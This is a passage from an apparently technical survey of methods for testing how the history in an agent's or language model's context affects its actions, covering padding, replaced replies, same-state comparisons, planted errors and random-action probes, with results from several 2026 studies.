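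All five models reasoned for less time when the input contained padding. On a separate set of mathematics problems, Rodionov and colleagues located the first candidate answer in the reasoning of Qwen3-32B, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma 4 31B, and found that most of the reduction came after that point in all three. To test whether the padding itself made a model stop checking, they took reasoning that Qwen3-32B had written with padding in its context, removed the last 64 tokens, and let the model continue with different amounts of padding. The model ended its reasoning within the next 64 tokens 21% of the time without padding and 46% of the time with 16,000 tokens of padding. The reasoning up to that point was identical, so the padding must have caused the difference.

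An evaluator should therefore record both the policy's score and how much it reasons in each arm. The benchmark should also include some difficult tasks, because when Rodionov and colleagues ran 30 of the problems 50 times each, accuracy fell mainly on the medium and hard ones.

*Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (2026) found little length effect on tasks where a model has to process many separate items in one prompt. Neither adding irrelevant text to each item nor moving that text changed the scores much. The prompts labelled the text as irrelevant, but the Shakespeare plays were labelled that way too, so labelling alone doesn't explain why the results disagree. Differences in task difficulty or the amount of padding might. Evaluators therefore have to measure the length effect for their own policy rather than assume its size.

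### Replacing the model's earlier replies

*What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of neutralisation. Li and colleagues used 627 tasks in six families, including code, database queries and function calls, and revealed each task's details over several turns. All five models did worse this way than when they received the complete instructions at once. Li and colleagues then replayed the recorded user messages, replaced every earlier model reply with "Acknowledged.", and had the model rewrite only its final reply.

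Across 2,973 conversations, neutral replacement raised the average score from 0.550 to 0.577 on a scale from 0 to 1, a gain of 0.027 (95% interval 0.013 to 0.041). This average combines much larger effects in opposite directions. Scores rose by 0.223 on function calls but fell by 0.133 on code, perhaps because the model's earlier drafts were useful for code. For DeepSeek V3.2, the average across all tasks fell by 0.149. On pass-or-fail tasks, the replacement turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures.

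Replacing the replies with one word also shortened the context, so Li and colleagues compared the one-word replacement with one that repeated "Acknowledged." to match the length of each original reply. On 264 conversations, the one-word version raised the score by 0.069 and the length-matched version by 0.068. The interval for the difference runs from −0.039 to 0.035, so the length of the filler had no detectable effect, although an effect of 0.03 or 0.04 could have gone unnoticed.

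However, Li and colleagues matched length by counting strings separated by spaces, not tokens. A function call such as `get_weather(city="Oslo",days=3)` and the word "Acknowledged." each count as one string, although the call contains many more tokens. When they checked conversations with Qwen3-14B, they found that token counts differed substantially. The conversations were also short, with fewer than five replaced replies on average and at most 1,000 tokens per reply. The result therefore doesn't conflict with the losses that Rodionov and colleagues found at 64,000 tokens.

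Li and colleagues next tested which earlier replies affected the score. They selected 237 conversations in which the model had done clearly worse than with the complete instructions. In each conversation, they replaced each earlier reply separately, and each time had the model rewrite all the later replies. At least one replacement raised the score in 151 of the conversations (63.7%). On average, 31.5% of the replacements in a conversation raised the score, 57.6% left it unchanged and 10.8% lowered it.

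The 63.7% figure probably overstates how often a specific reply caused the failure. Each conversation received about six edits, and every edit also gave the model another attempt at the rest of the task. Suppose, for illustration, that another attempt at a failed task succeeds by luck 10% of the time. Six independent attempts would then produce at least one success in 47% of conversations (1 − 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.47), even if the edits did nothing. Outcomes varied between attempts, even at temperature 0. When Li and colleagues repeated 60 of the edits with the largest effects, only 43 gave the same kind of result in all three runs.

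An unedited-replay control on 40 conversations with Qwen3-14B tested whether the edits helped beyond giving the model extra attempts. In this control, the model rewrote the later replies with nothing replaced. Single edits scored 0.085 higher than these replays on average, with an interval of 0.027 to 0.154. Of 219 edits, 57 did better than the unedited replay, 35 worse and 127 the same. Editing therefore improves scores on average beyond the effect of extra attempts, but the control doesn't show how many of the 151 improved conversations would have improved without an edit.

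Replacing all the earlier replies in the same 40 conversations raised the score by 0.358 with short filler and 0.367 with matched filler, again compared with an unedited replay. These gains are much larger than the 0.027 in the full set, probably because Li and colleagues had selected conversations that went badly. An evaluator who tests padding only on failed runs also needs an unedited replay as a control, since some of those runs would succeed on a second attempt with the context unchanged. Neutral filler replaces both correct and incorrect replies, so these experiments can't show whether errors in the history lowered the score.

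### When the padding is itself unfamiliar

The main objection to padding is that it replaces one unusual input with another. A policy has probably never chosen a move after 2,800 tokens of spaces or part of a Shakespeare play. If its score falls, the unfamiliar input may be the cause, and a real history of the same length might not lower the score. HyperCLOVAX-Think's results with English prose suggest that this can happen. Masked tokens don't avoid the problem either, since Du and colleagues connect their results to earlier work that attributes such effects to uneven training across input positions.

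Evaluators can partly answer the objection by using several types of padding with the same number of tokens. If whitespace, symbols and prose all lower the score by about the same amount, the content of any one of them is unlikely to be responsible. Rodionov and colleagues replaced the Shakespeare plays with mathematical lemmas and proofs and got nearly the same accuracy. For gpt-oss-120b it was 64.0% with the plays and 63.5% with the mathematics, and for Qwen3.5-27B it was 67.8% and 68.0%. If the drops differ between types, the evaluator should report all of them. The smallest drop is the most cautious estimate of the effect of length, provided that none of the padding helps the policy.

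It also helps to add the same padding to a simple task unrelated to the benchmark, such as copying a sentence, that the policy does reliably without padding. If the policy now fails, the padding disrupts it too broadly, and the evaluator should choose different padding. Passing this check doesn't prove that the padding is harmless, because Llama recited its evidence almost perfectly while its answers got worse.

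A more direct test is to train the model on padded examples first, so that padding is familiar. Rodionov and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo-3-7B-Think-SFT on a dataset in which about three-quarters of the examples began with up to 16,000 tokens of irrelevant text or conversation. They then tested it on 500 math problems with 32,000 tokens of padding.

| | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with padding | Reasoning tokens alone | Reasoning tokens with padding |
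|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 94.5% | 91.4% | 2,671 | 1,908 |
| After fine-tuning | 96.1% | 93.8% | 2,869 | 2,806 |

After fine-tuning on padded inputs, padding barely shortened the model's reasoning, but it still lowered accuracy by 2.3 points, compared with 3.1 before. Those two losses are too similar to tell apart with 500 problems. Unfamiliar input therefore seems to explain why this model reasoned less, but it may not explain most of the lost accuracy. The test padding was twice as long as any in the fine-tuning data, so some of the remaining loss could come from unfamiliarity with inputs of that length.

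## Comparing one state reached through different histories

Padding tests the effect of a history's length, and neutral replacement removes the model's good and bad replies together. To test how a history's content affects a policy's choice, an evaluator can query the policy at one state after two different histories. This *same-state comparison* keeps the state fixed, unlike a comparison of full runs. In the grid game, the robot can reach B2 by moving right and then up, or by moving up and then right. Both routes leave it on the same square, without the key, after two moves, so the best next move is the same.

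### Building and querying a pair

1. Build two histories that the environment's rules allow and that end in the same state.
2. Check that everything else the policy receives is equal, including the instructions, the current observation, the tools and any clock or step counter.
3. Use only those checks to decide which pairs to keep. An evaluator who drops pairs after seeing the actions can produce almost any result.
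4. Freeze the weights and query the policy after each history with the same random seed. Repeat this with several seeds.
5. Save the actions, then compare them.

The evaluator can check steps 1 and 2 with rebuilt context, which discards the history. Both members of a pair should then produce identical inputs. If the inputs differ, the evaluator has changed something besides the history.

| Source of the pair | Example | What to check |
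|---|---|---|
| Reordered moves | Two orders of the same chess moves lead to one position | Hidden parts of the state, such as earlier positions that count towards a draw by repetition |
| Detours | The robot takes two roundabout routes to the same square | The length of both records and the steps remaining |
| Restored checkpoints | The evaluator saves a run part-way, then restores the same environment under two versions of the record | Whether the restored environment behaves like the original |
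| Another episode's history | The policy receives its current observation with the record of a different run | Whether the record contradicts the present |

Reordering moves gives the cleanest comparison, because both records have the same length and contain the same moves. A detour lengthens the record and may use up part of a step limit, so it is better to compare two detours of equal length than a detour with a direct route.

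When an evaluator can't easily find two routes to one state, they can restore a saved checkpoint and edit the history shown to the policy. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) saved tool-using agents part-way through tasks on two benchmarks, AgentCE-Bench and AppWorld. To test the method, they ran the same scripted actions in the original environment and in five restored copies. All six runs ended in the same state for each of the 220 test checkpoints. An edited record tests how the policy responds to the record's contents, whether or not they are true, because the edited history did not actually lead to the restored state.

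### Measuring the difference

Let P(a) and Q(a) be the probabilities that the policy gives to action a after the two histories. The *total variation distance* between them is

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ_a |P(a) − Q(a)|.

The distance runs from 0, when the probabilities are identical, to 1, when the policy never chooses the same action after both histories. For example, if the policy on B2 gives right, down and left the probabilities (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) after one history and (0.40, 0.50, 0.10) after the other, the distance is ½ × (0.30 + 0.30 + 0) = 0.30. This is the amount of probability that moves from right to down.

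Using the same random draw for both queries makes this visible in single actions. Suppose the software draws a number between 0 and 1 and assigns the lowest part of the range to right, the next part to down and the top tenth to left. With a shared number, the actions differ only when it falls between 0.40 and 0.70, which happens 30% of the time. With separate draws, they would differ 61% of the time. But two separate draws after the *same* history would also differ, 46% of the time for one history and 58% for the other.

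Many hosted models don't return probabilities or accept a seed, so the evaluator has to estimate P and Q from repeated queries. Sampling noise in these estimates exaggerates the distance. With true probabilities of (0.70, 0.20, 0.10), two batches of 20 queries after the same history would differ by about 0.15 on average by chance. The evaluator should therefore query each history in two batches and check that the distance between histories clearly exceeds the distance between batches from the same history.

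*REPLAYLENS* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) corrects for chance differently. It subtracts the average rate at which actions differ within one history from the rate at which they differ between histories, which gives 0.61 − 0.52 = 0.09 in the example. In general, the result is ½ Σ_a (P(a) − Q(a))². Like total variation distance, it is zero when the probabilities match, but the two measures are on different scales, so an evaluator shouldn't compare their values.

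A distance of 0.30 also doesn't show that either history makes the policy worse. From B2, right and down both begin a two-move route to the key on C1, so moving probability between them costs nothing. If the same 0.30 had moved from right to up, each such choice would have added two moves to the route, or 0.6 moves on average. More generally, if v(a) is the expected score after taking action a and then continuing well, the second history costs the policy

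Σ_a [P(a) − Q(a)] v(a).

### When the history should change the action

If the context contains the complete state, sensitivity to the history is a defect when it lowers the score and harmless when it only changes which of several equally good actions the policy chooses.

If the current observation leaves something out, as in the grid game that hides whether the robot holds the key, a policy that ignores the history is the defective one. Strictly speaking, the two histories then end in different states that look alike. The evaluator can still hold everything else equal and check whether the action changes, but must also check whether it changes in the right direction.

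Xu and colleagues tested both situations with one design. They gave GPT-6 Astra 24 records, each pairing one of four data-sampling strategies with the score it had earned, and asked it to choose a strategy for new tasks. Reordering whole records preserves all the relevant information, while swapping scores between strategies changes which one looks best. Across 48 sets of histories, reordering changed none of Astra's choices, and swapping scores produced a corrected disagreement of 0.807. In both cases Astra chose the strategy with the highest average recorded score, so on these histories it correctly ignored the order of the records and responded to the scores.

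An ordinary score can fail to show this difference. Xu and colleagues also trained five pairs of small models to choose the action with the highest total score in a record. One model in each pair added up the entries, and the other read them in sequence. The two models in each pair made identical choices on the original records. When the entries were reordered, the adding models changed none of their choices, while the sequential models changed 54% to 80% of theirs.

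Following the history can also lower a score without being a mistake. In a longer task, Astra began with eight past results, ran three new experiments and submitted a final configuration. Swapping the past scores lowered its final result from 0.618 to 0.359, but the result of a random search that used the same records also fell, from 0.610 to 0.443. Much of Astra's drop therefore comes from the false data, although Astra relied on that data more than was useful once it had new measurements.

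### The Counterfactual Memory Audit

The most thorough same-state comparison of a robot policy is the Counterfactual Memory Audit, introduced in *Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It* (Zhang, Xiang and Chen, 2026). It is designed for decisions that should depend on the history. In the paper's Put Back task, a robot takes a block from one of several trays and later has to return it to the same tray. By then the trays are empty, so the current image doesn't show where the block came from.

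The researchers built pairs of histories in which the block came from different trays but the final inputs were identical, including images, joint positions, instruction, controller state and clocks. They excluded any pair whose final inputs did not match and never replaced a pair after seeing its actions. The main policy, Mem-0, keeps its history in a memory bank, so they queried it once with each memory, using the same random seed. They then scored each saved action twice, once for each tray the block could have come from.

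The audit has four levels:

| Level | Question | Put Back (64 pairs) | Swap (24 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Does a different memory change the action? | In every pair, by 0.054 on average | In every pair, by 0.059 on average |
| Choice | Does each memory lead to the tray it calls for? | 72.9% of the time | 50% of the time |
| Matched-world value | Does the action make more physical progress when the memory matches the world? | Yes, by 0.185 | No, −0.019 |
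| Reliability | Are the choices right with both memories and every seed? | 20 of 64 pairs | 0 of 24 pairs |

The choice level uses a score that Zhang and colleagues call *faithfulness*. Let A₀ and A₁ be the actions after the two memories. Y₀(A) is +1 if action A heads for the tray that is correct in world 0, −1 if it heads for the other tray and 0 if its direction is unclear. Y₁ does the same for world 1. Then

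F = average of ½ [Y₀(A₀) + Y₁(A₁)].

A policy that always chooses correctly scores 1. One that goes to the same tray whatever its memory contains scores 0, because it is right in one world and wrong in the other. An equivalent formula is F = 2 × (share correct) + (share unclear) − 1. For Put Back, F was 0.529, with about 7% of the choices unclear and 20% wrong.

The value level also uses both worlds. If V_w(A) measures progress towards the correct tray in world w, it is the average of

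½ [V₀(A₀) − V₀(A₁) + V₁(A₁) − V₁(A₀)].

This catches cases in which an action leans towards the right tray but makes little progress.

The Swap task shows that a policy's memory can change the robot's movements without changing where it puts a block. In this task the robot exchanges two identical blocks among three trays, and the audit tested the moment after it had lifted a block. The two memories in each pair always produced different movements but led to the same tray. Because the movements differed slightly more than in Put Back, an evaluator who measured only action distance would have concluded that the policy used its memory at least as much in Swap as in Put Back.

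In Put Back, 20 of the 64 pairs were reliable, meaning they passed all six queries (two memories with three seeds each). If every query had independently been correct 72.9% of the time, only about 10 pairs would have passed. More passed because the failures cluster. When the block belonged at one particular target, the policy chose correctly 11.5% of the time, compared with 86.5% to 97.9% at the other three. The failure seems tied to that target rather than to a generally unreliable memory, but Zhang and colleagues didn't vary the target's position separately, so they can't say that position caused it.

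They also tested whether irrelevant differences in the history affected the choice. For 48 pairs, they gave each starting tray two detour routes with different movements but the same number of memory updates and the same ending. The policy chose correctly 75.3% of the time after one route and 75.7% after the other. Because a non-significant difference wouldn't prove that the route was irrelevant, they used an *equivalence test*, which requires the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference to fall within limits set in advance. All the intervals fell within the limits, which were ±0.10 for correct choices and ±0.05 for physical value. The result covers only these two mirror-image routes.

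Despite the audit's results, the policy succeeded in 20 out of 20 runs of the full Put Back task and 19 out of 20 of the full Swap task. One reason is that a robot can correct a bad first movement later. Another is that the constructed situations may be rare, and Zhang and colleagues couldn't reproduce the exact Swap pairs in ordinary runs. The audit therefore shows that Mem-0 couldn't make that particular choice from memory, but not how often a normal run depends on that choice.

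Noise nearly hid the effect of memory when retrained versions of Mem-0 ran on a physical robot. Changing the random seed moved the joints by 0.0674 radians, about nine times as much as swapping the memory did. The robot selected the correct target in 6 of 32 Put Back runs, and none of the eight pairs was correct in all of its runs.

### Swapping in another episode's history

Comparing single actions from the same state can miss an effect that appears later. When Zhang and colleagues tested Put Back at an earlier moment, every first movement was too ambiguous to classify, but in all the runs that continued from there, the robot eventually headed for the tray in its memory.

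They made this effect clearer by letting a run proceed normally, then replacing its history with that of a *donor* episode in which the block had come from a different tray. They did this 48 times with Mem-0 and 48 times with a second policy, BridgeVLA++. Every run went to the donor's tray, so none succeeded. When they instead took out each run's own history and put it back, BridgeVLA++ succeeded 48 times and Mem-0 47 times. Replacing the history therefore did almost no harm in itself, and the donor history's content caused the failures.

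Tirmazi (2026), in *Context Compaction for World Models*, used a donor history to measure how much a model uses distant context. A world model, unlike a policy, predicts what an observer will see after an action, but the same test applies to both. Tirmazi trained small world models on randomly generated grids of video-game rooms and asked them to predict a room that the observer had visited before. The models made each prediction twice, once with the normal context and once with everything before the latest five steps replaced by a donor history, which was the same number of steps from another world. The drop in accuracy is the *context retrieval gain*.

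For rooms last visited 64 to 127 steps earlier, the gain was 0.54 for a standard transformer and 0.39 for a design that stores less information per step. As a negative control, Tirmazi used rooms last visited more than 128 steps earlier, beyond the model's context limit. Neither version of the context contained the earlier visit, so the gain should have been zero, but it was 0.03 to 0.06. This suggests that swapping has a small effect of its own.

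A donor history has an advantage over padding because it has the right length and looks like the inputs the model was trained on, but it can mislead. A model that draws on rooms from the wrong world may do worse than one with no distant context, so the gain can reflect both the loss of useful information and harm from false information.

### Histories that contain errors

The most common worry about cumulative context is that a policy's mistakes lead to more mistakes. Sinha and colleagues tested this with their running-total task. They filled the conversation with artificial past answers, controlled the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. The number of turns stayed the same, so a decline at higher error rates couldn't come from length. Every version requires the same operation, adding one number, but the histories don't end in exactly the same state because the last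 reported total can differ.

Accuracy at turn 100 fell steadily as the share of wrong answers in the history rose, an effect Sinha and colleagues call *self-conditioning*. With an error-free history, models of more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100, whereas smaller ones had already declined. Greater size therefore nearly removed the effect of length, but the large models still got worse when the history contained errors. The exceptions were Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering. Their accuracy stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong, and their reasoning didn't refer back to those answers.

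Newer results show that reasoning doesn't always prevent the problem. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, gave 11 reasoning models difficult problems, either alone or with an incorrect solution to check first. These are the accuracies on 13 problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, with 16 attempts at each:

| Model | Problem alone | With one incorrect solution |
|---|---|---|
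| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.2% | 90.4% |
| GPT-5 | 87.5% | 81.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54.8% | 31.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9% | 18.8% |

The losses for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro were small, and on another competition GPT-5 scored slightly higher with the incorrect solution. The open models lost much more, and most of them still did when the prompt said the solution was wrong. On an arithmetic puzzle, the models' new answers were also similar in structure to the incorrect one.

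Qwen3 models appear in both experiments, with opposite results, most likely because the tasks differ. In the running total, a model can ignore its old answers and redo the sum, but Cheng and colleagues instructed models to examine a full incorrect argument, which brought that argument into their reasoning.

Susceptibility varies just as widely in other tests. In *The Cost of Conversation*, Suresh, Sonale and colleagues (2026) planted a wrong guess in conversations about a video, while the video and all the clues stayed in the context. Accuracy fell from 44.6% to 15.7% for Qwen3-VL-8B but only from 48.2% to 46.0% for GPT-4.1. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) found that planted mistakes lowered performance on mathematics and coding problems by about 40% in models that included GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. GPT-4.1 is in both studies, so a model that resists planted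 errors on one task may not resist them on another.

An error in the record can do harm because the policy acts as if it were true or because the policy copies its wording. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, separated these two causes in six small models of at most 1.7 billion parameters. Each test held one decision fixed and varied how the context recorded a failed tool call. Recording the call and its error message raised the probability of repeating the call from 0.06 to 0.54. Gumaan then replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement and found that the presence of the call's wording accounted for 83% of the increase.

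Deleting the failed call restored the exact context that had produced the mistake, and the models repeated the mistake more often than under any other arrangement. Replacing the call with a description of what had gone wrong removed 76% of the effect. Whether larger models copy failed calls in the same way is untested.

Past errors may also be useful. In *When to Intervene?* (2026), agents that had recovered from one error recovered from 76.0% of later errors of the same type, compared with 56.8% of later errors overall. The comparison uses naturally occurring runs, so the difference may only mean that some kinds of error are easier to fix.

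Pakhomov and colleagues tested what happens when the environment still contains the result of the error. They used AgentCE-Bench, where an agent fills in a plan, and restored 319 states in which the agent had already entered a wrong value. They presented these states with four versions of the record and had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 continue.

| Record | Share of the next targets filled correctly |
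|---|---|
| Original, with the error | 50.1% |
| Error rewritten as a correct, completed action | 43.7% |
| Original plus a note with no information | 50.6% |
| Original plus a note that identifies the error and gives the correct value | 65.8% |

The rewritten record contains the correct value and no visible mistake, yet it led to the worst results. It also makes the work look finished, which could make a model less likely to return to the wrong entry. That would explain at most part of the loss, because most of it fell on other entries.

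On AppWorld, which simulates everyday applications, Pakhomov and colleagues separately varied whether the record of a database write reported success and whether the database contained the change. The table gives the share of tasks completed.

| Record of the step | Change missing from the database | Change present in the database |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 28.5% | 48.9% |
| Failure | 45.4% | 38.5% |

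Both models did better when the record was true. The report of failure also included a statement that no data had changed, so its wording may explain part of the difference. An evaluator should therefore check whether the environment still contains the effects of errors in the history before removing those errors or concluding that they hurt a policy.

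## Using random actions as a probe

Pakhomov and colleagues edited a record without changing the environment. An evaluator can disturb a run more broadly by drawing actions at random, which requires little knowledge of the task. Random actions have three easily confused uses. A policy that picks every action at random gives a baseline score. Random actions executed during a run move the trained policy to states it might not reach by itself. Random actions written into the history, with the state unchanged, test how the policy responds to the record alone.

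### Executed, recorded or both

Suppose the robot in the grid game is on B2 without the key, and the evaluator draws two random moves, up and left. The harness can execute the moves, write them into the history, do both, or do neither.

| Random moves | What cumulative context tests | What rebuilt context tests |
|---|---|---|
| Executed and recorded | A new state and a new record together | The new state |
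| Executed, not recorded | The new state, after a record that doesn't explain it | The new state |
| Recorded, not executed | The new record in the old state | Only the harness, since the input should be unchanged |
| Neither | The baseline | The baseline |

The random moves put the robot on A3, four moves from the key instead of two. Under cumulative context, the model also sees a record of two pointless moves. If its score falls, either the new starting square or the record could be the cause. To separate them, the evaluator needs a rebuilt arm that also starts from A3. The simplest way is to draw the random moves once per task, save the resulting state, and restore it in both arms with the same number of steps left.

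Suppose, using invented numbers, that random moves lower the score from 80% to 45% under cumulative context and from 75% to 60% under rebuilt context. Under rebuilt context, the new states lower the score by 15 points without any record of the moves, so about 20 of the 35 points lost under cumulative context probably come from the record. This estimate assumes that harder states lower the score by the same amount under both protocols.

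Recording moves without executing them can make the record contradict the observation. If the record shows moves up and left but the observation still puts the robot on B2, the mismatch itself may confuse the policy. Moves that cancel out, such as up and then down, avoid this problem because the robot could have made them and still be on B2.

### The score of a random policy

A random policy's score is often a better baseline than zero. In *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, Keshari (2026) trained policies on eight video games from ProcGen, a benchmark that generates new levels from random seeds. Each policy trained on 200 levels and then played levels from a held-out set of 100. Researchers usually report the difference between the training and held-out scores. Keshari's rule is to also measure a random policy on both sets, using the same draws of levels and the same harness.

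The table gives held-out scores for five of the games. A *sampled* policy draws each action from its probabilities, while a *greedy* one always takes the most probable action.

| Game | Random policy | Trained policy, sampled | Trained policy, greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruitbot | −2.66 | 22.89 | 25.79 |
| Starpilot | 1.67 | 18.35 | 17.89 |
| Coinrun | 3.28 | 5.72 | 3.57 |
| Miner | 1.17 | 5.93 | 0.60 |
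| Heist | 3.15 | 2.88 | 0.45 |

In heist, the policy's score of 2.88 means that it finished about 29% of the levels, while random play finished about 32%. Without that comparison, the score could be mistaken for modest ability. In miner, the same weights score five times as much as random play when actions are sampled, but less than random play when actions are greedy. In fruitbot, though, greedy play did better than sampling.

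Keshari suspects that a greedy policy can repeat a failing route where random play would eventually reach the goal. Another possible cause is that several of ProcGen's 15 actions do the same thing, so greedy selection can miss the policy's preferred behaviour because its probability is split between duplicates. But adding up the duplicates' probabilities before choosing didn't raise the scores, which makes that explanation less likely. Keshari also looked at 11 codebases that test on held-out levels. All of them sampled this kind of policy's actions, and nine did so without an explicit setting at the point where the evaluation code chooses actions.

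The random policy's score also helps check the harness when measuring a protocol gap. A random policy ignores its context, so its average score should be the same under cumulative and rebuilt context. If it isn't, the two arms differ in something besides context, such as the step limit.

Greedy actions alone can create a protocol gap. Suppose the environment has no randomness and the robot returns to an earlier state. Under rebuilt context, a greedy policy receives the same input as before, unless the input includes a step counter, so it makes the same move and repeats the loop until its steps run out. Under cumulative context, the input has grown, so the policy may choose differently. An evaluator who finds that rebuilt context does badly with greedy actions should repeat the comparison with sampled actions.

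Beating a random policy is a low bar. Keshari notes that a policy trained without seeing the screen would be a stricter reference. In dodgeball, the trained policy scored 1.09 against a floor of 0.47, but it scored −0.02 on an older scale where zero is the score of such a blind policy.

### How four steps shape the next sixty

The clearest test of a bad record uses a scripted loop instead of random moves. In *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied *conversational inertia*, the tendency of language models to imitate their own earlier replies as if those replies were examples of how to do the task. Qwen3-8B repeated its previous action 22% of the time in a maze and 28% of the time in a crafting game. Those rates don't prove that the model was copying, because walking down a corridor also requires repeated moves.

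Their maze experiment is stronger evidence. Wan and colleagues fixed the robot's position and its goal and wrote two four-step histories. One was a direct route to the current position (left, left, up, up), and the other was a loop (right, left, right, left). The model then played 64 episodes of up to 60 steps from that position under each of three protocols:

- cumulative context;
- truncation to the latest six turns;
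- periodic clearing, in which the harness cuts the record back to the latest turn whenever it reaches 12 turns.

The looping history lowered performance under all three. After it, the score was 3.1 with truncation and 32.8 with clearing, matching 2 and 21 successes in 64 episodes. Performance stayed low with truncation even though the four scripted steps were gone within a few moves, probably because the model had by then added its own copies of the loop. Those copies kept the six-turn window full of bad examples, while clearing leaves only one turn to copy.

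The history of the direct route also includes more of the maze's walls, because that route passes more squares. This could explain part of the difference between the good and bad histories. It can't explain the difference between truncation and clearing, since both began with the same loop. Wan and colleagues didn't test the model with the current state alone, so the experiment doesn't show how well it would do with no history.

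They also compared the protocols on eight tasks, including the maze, household chores, web shopping and word games. These are the average scores:

| Model | Cumulative | Latest six turns | Periodic clearing | Clearing plus a summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 54.4 | 64.9 | 68.9 | 68.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.3 | 58.6 | 59.2 | 57.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 64.6 | 66.0 | 71.1 | 67.5 |

With clearing, the record grows from one turn to 11 and then shrinks again, so it averages six turns, the same as with truncation. Average length therefore can't explain why clearing did better. Adding a summary of the deleted turns gave no further benefit on average. Wan and colleagues tuned the settings for truncation and clearing, which may slightly exaggerate both methods' advantage over cumulative context.

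The history was useful on some tasks, which the averages don't show. GPT-4o-mini completed 62.0% of the household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation, with cumulative context and 54.5% with clearing. Of 50 ALFWorld tasks examined with Qwen3-8B, nine had a success rate at least 30 points higher with clearing than with six-turn truncation, and one had a rate at least 30 points lower. Some of the nine required the agent to remember which places it had already searched, and clearing lets the history grow past six turns before erasing it. In another task, the agent concluded after an unexpected result that the task was impossible and kept replying "exit" until the harness cleared its history.

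Training can also reduce the problem. Wan and colleagues had the model choose an action in the same state with a long record and with a short one. They then trained it to prefer the choice it made with the short record, which required no rewards from the environment. Qwen3-8B's average rose from 54.4 to 59.0 with cumulative context and from 68.9 to 72.5 with clearing.

### Recovering from a mistake

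Executed random actions test whether a policy can recover from an unfamiliar state. A policy's own mistakes provide a more realistic test, because they lead to the bad states that it actually reaches. He, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *PIVOTOPD*, collected such mistakes from Qwen3-8B in ALFWorld. A solver with access to the full state calculated L(s), the smallest number of turns needed to finish the task from state s. An action counts as a *pivotal mistake* if

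L(s_{t+1}) > L(s_t),

meaning that it leaves the agent further from the goal or makes the task impossible.

Qwen3-8B failed 111 of 140 tasks, and 72 of the failed runs contained a pivotal mistake. He and colleagues replayed each of these from the first such mistake, several times per condition, and sometimes forced the agent to take the solver's action:

| What they changed | Success | 95% interval |
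|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.2% | 3.8 to 13.0 |
| Let the model choose again at the mistake | 6.9% | 2.4 to 12.2 |
| Forced one correct action later in the run (51 runs) | 17.2% | 8.3 to 27.5 |
| Replaced the mistake with the correct action | 59.0% | 48.3 to 69.8 |
| Kept the mistake, then forced two correct actions | 58.3% | 47.6 to 69.1 |

Most of these states were recoverable, since two good actions after the mistake helped about as much as preventing it, but the model rarely recovered without help. Letting it choose again at the step where it made the mistake made no difference, probably because it had assigned its wrong actions a median probability of 0.999.

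The forced actions changed both the state and the record of past turns. The agent's context included up to five of those turns, so after two forced actions it contained two good examples to copy. The recovery could come from the better state, the better record or both. To find out which, an evaluator could restore the state after the forced actions and let the policy continue with a rebuilt context.

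He and colleagues later let four versions of the model continue from the same 72 mistakes without help. The original recovered in 8.3% of replays. A version trained with a standard method, in which a copy of the model with extra information corrects its replies, recovered in 20.3%. Their own method teaches the model both to avoid pivotal mistakes and to recover from them. Training only avoidance gave a recovery rate of 45.8%, and training both skills gave 72.7%. Recovery from the same states therefore depends on the policy, so one policy's low recovery rate doesn't measure how hard those states are.

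### When discarding the history prevents recovery

Wan and colleagues' results might suggest that the safest record is none at all. Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found a case where that fails. They tested language models on Tower of Hanoi and on Checkers Jumping, in which n red and n blue checkers swap sides along a single row in (n + 1)² − 1 moves. The prompt explained the optimal strategy, so the models only had to carry it out. Pushkin and Abbé compared three kinds of run:

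- In *single-shot* runs, the model wrote the whole solution in one reply.
- In *restarted* runs, it wrote as many steps as it could, then continued in a new prompt that contained only the state it had reached.
- In *state-only* runs, every prompt contained only the current state, and the model wrote one move and the resulting state.

State-only runs generally did best, but they performed poorly on larger versions of Checkers Jumping. OpenAI's o4-mini solved 14% of puzzles with n = 11 and none with n = 12. Its errors clustered on a few hard steps, some of which it got wrong more than half the time. Voting among repeated answers raised success to only 16% at n = 12 and left it at zero at n = 13, because the model kept making the same error.

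These errors were permanent because the harness copied each new state from the model's reply. In a typical failure, o4-mini left one red checker out of a long row when writing out the new board. The next prompt contained the wrong board and no earlier board to compare it with. Rebuilt context normally takes the state from the environment. That would probably have prevented most of these failures, since o4-mini made far more errors in updating the board than in choosing moves. An evaluator should therefore check whether the state in a rebuilt context comes from the environment or from the model.

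GPT-5.2 was an exception to the general pattern, as restarted runs beat state-only runs on its larger puzzles. At n = 15, it got its hardest step right in half of the samples when it started there and in all of them when it started two steps earlier. The board at that step was the same in both cases, so the correct steps it had just written must have helped.

Pushkin and Abbé's method, LEAD, uses this effect. When repeated answers disagree, the model writes out eight steps from the current state and eight from the previous one, and the harness takes votes from these longer answers. LEAD raised o4-mini's success to 56% at n = 12 and 76% at n = 13, though at n = 13 it used about 15 times as many tokens as plain state-only runs.

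### Random openings in chess

A random history can also carry information that the evaluator didn't intend. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained small language models to predict the next character in transcripts of 16 million human chess games. The larger model won 69.6% of its games against the weakest level of the chess engine Stockfish, but only 16.7% when games began with 20 random moves.

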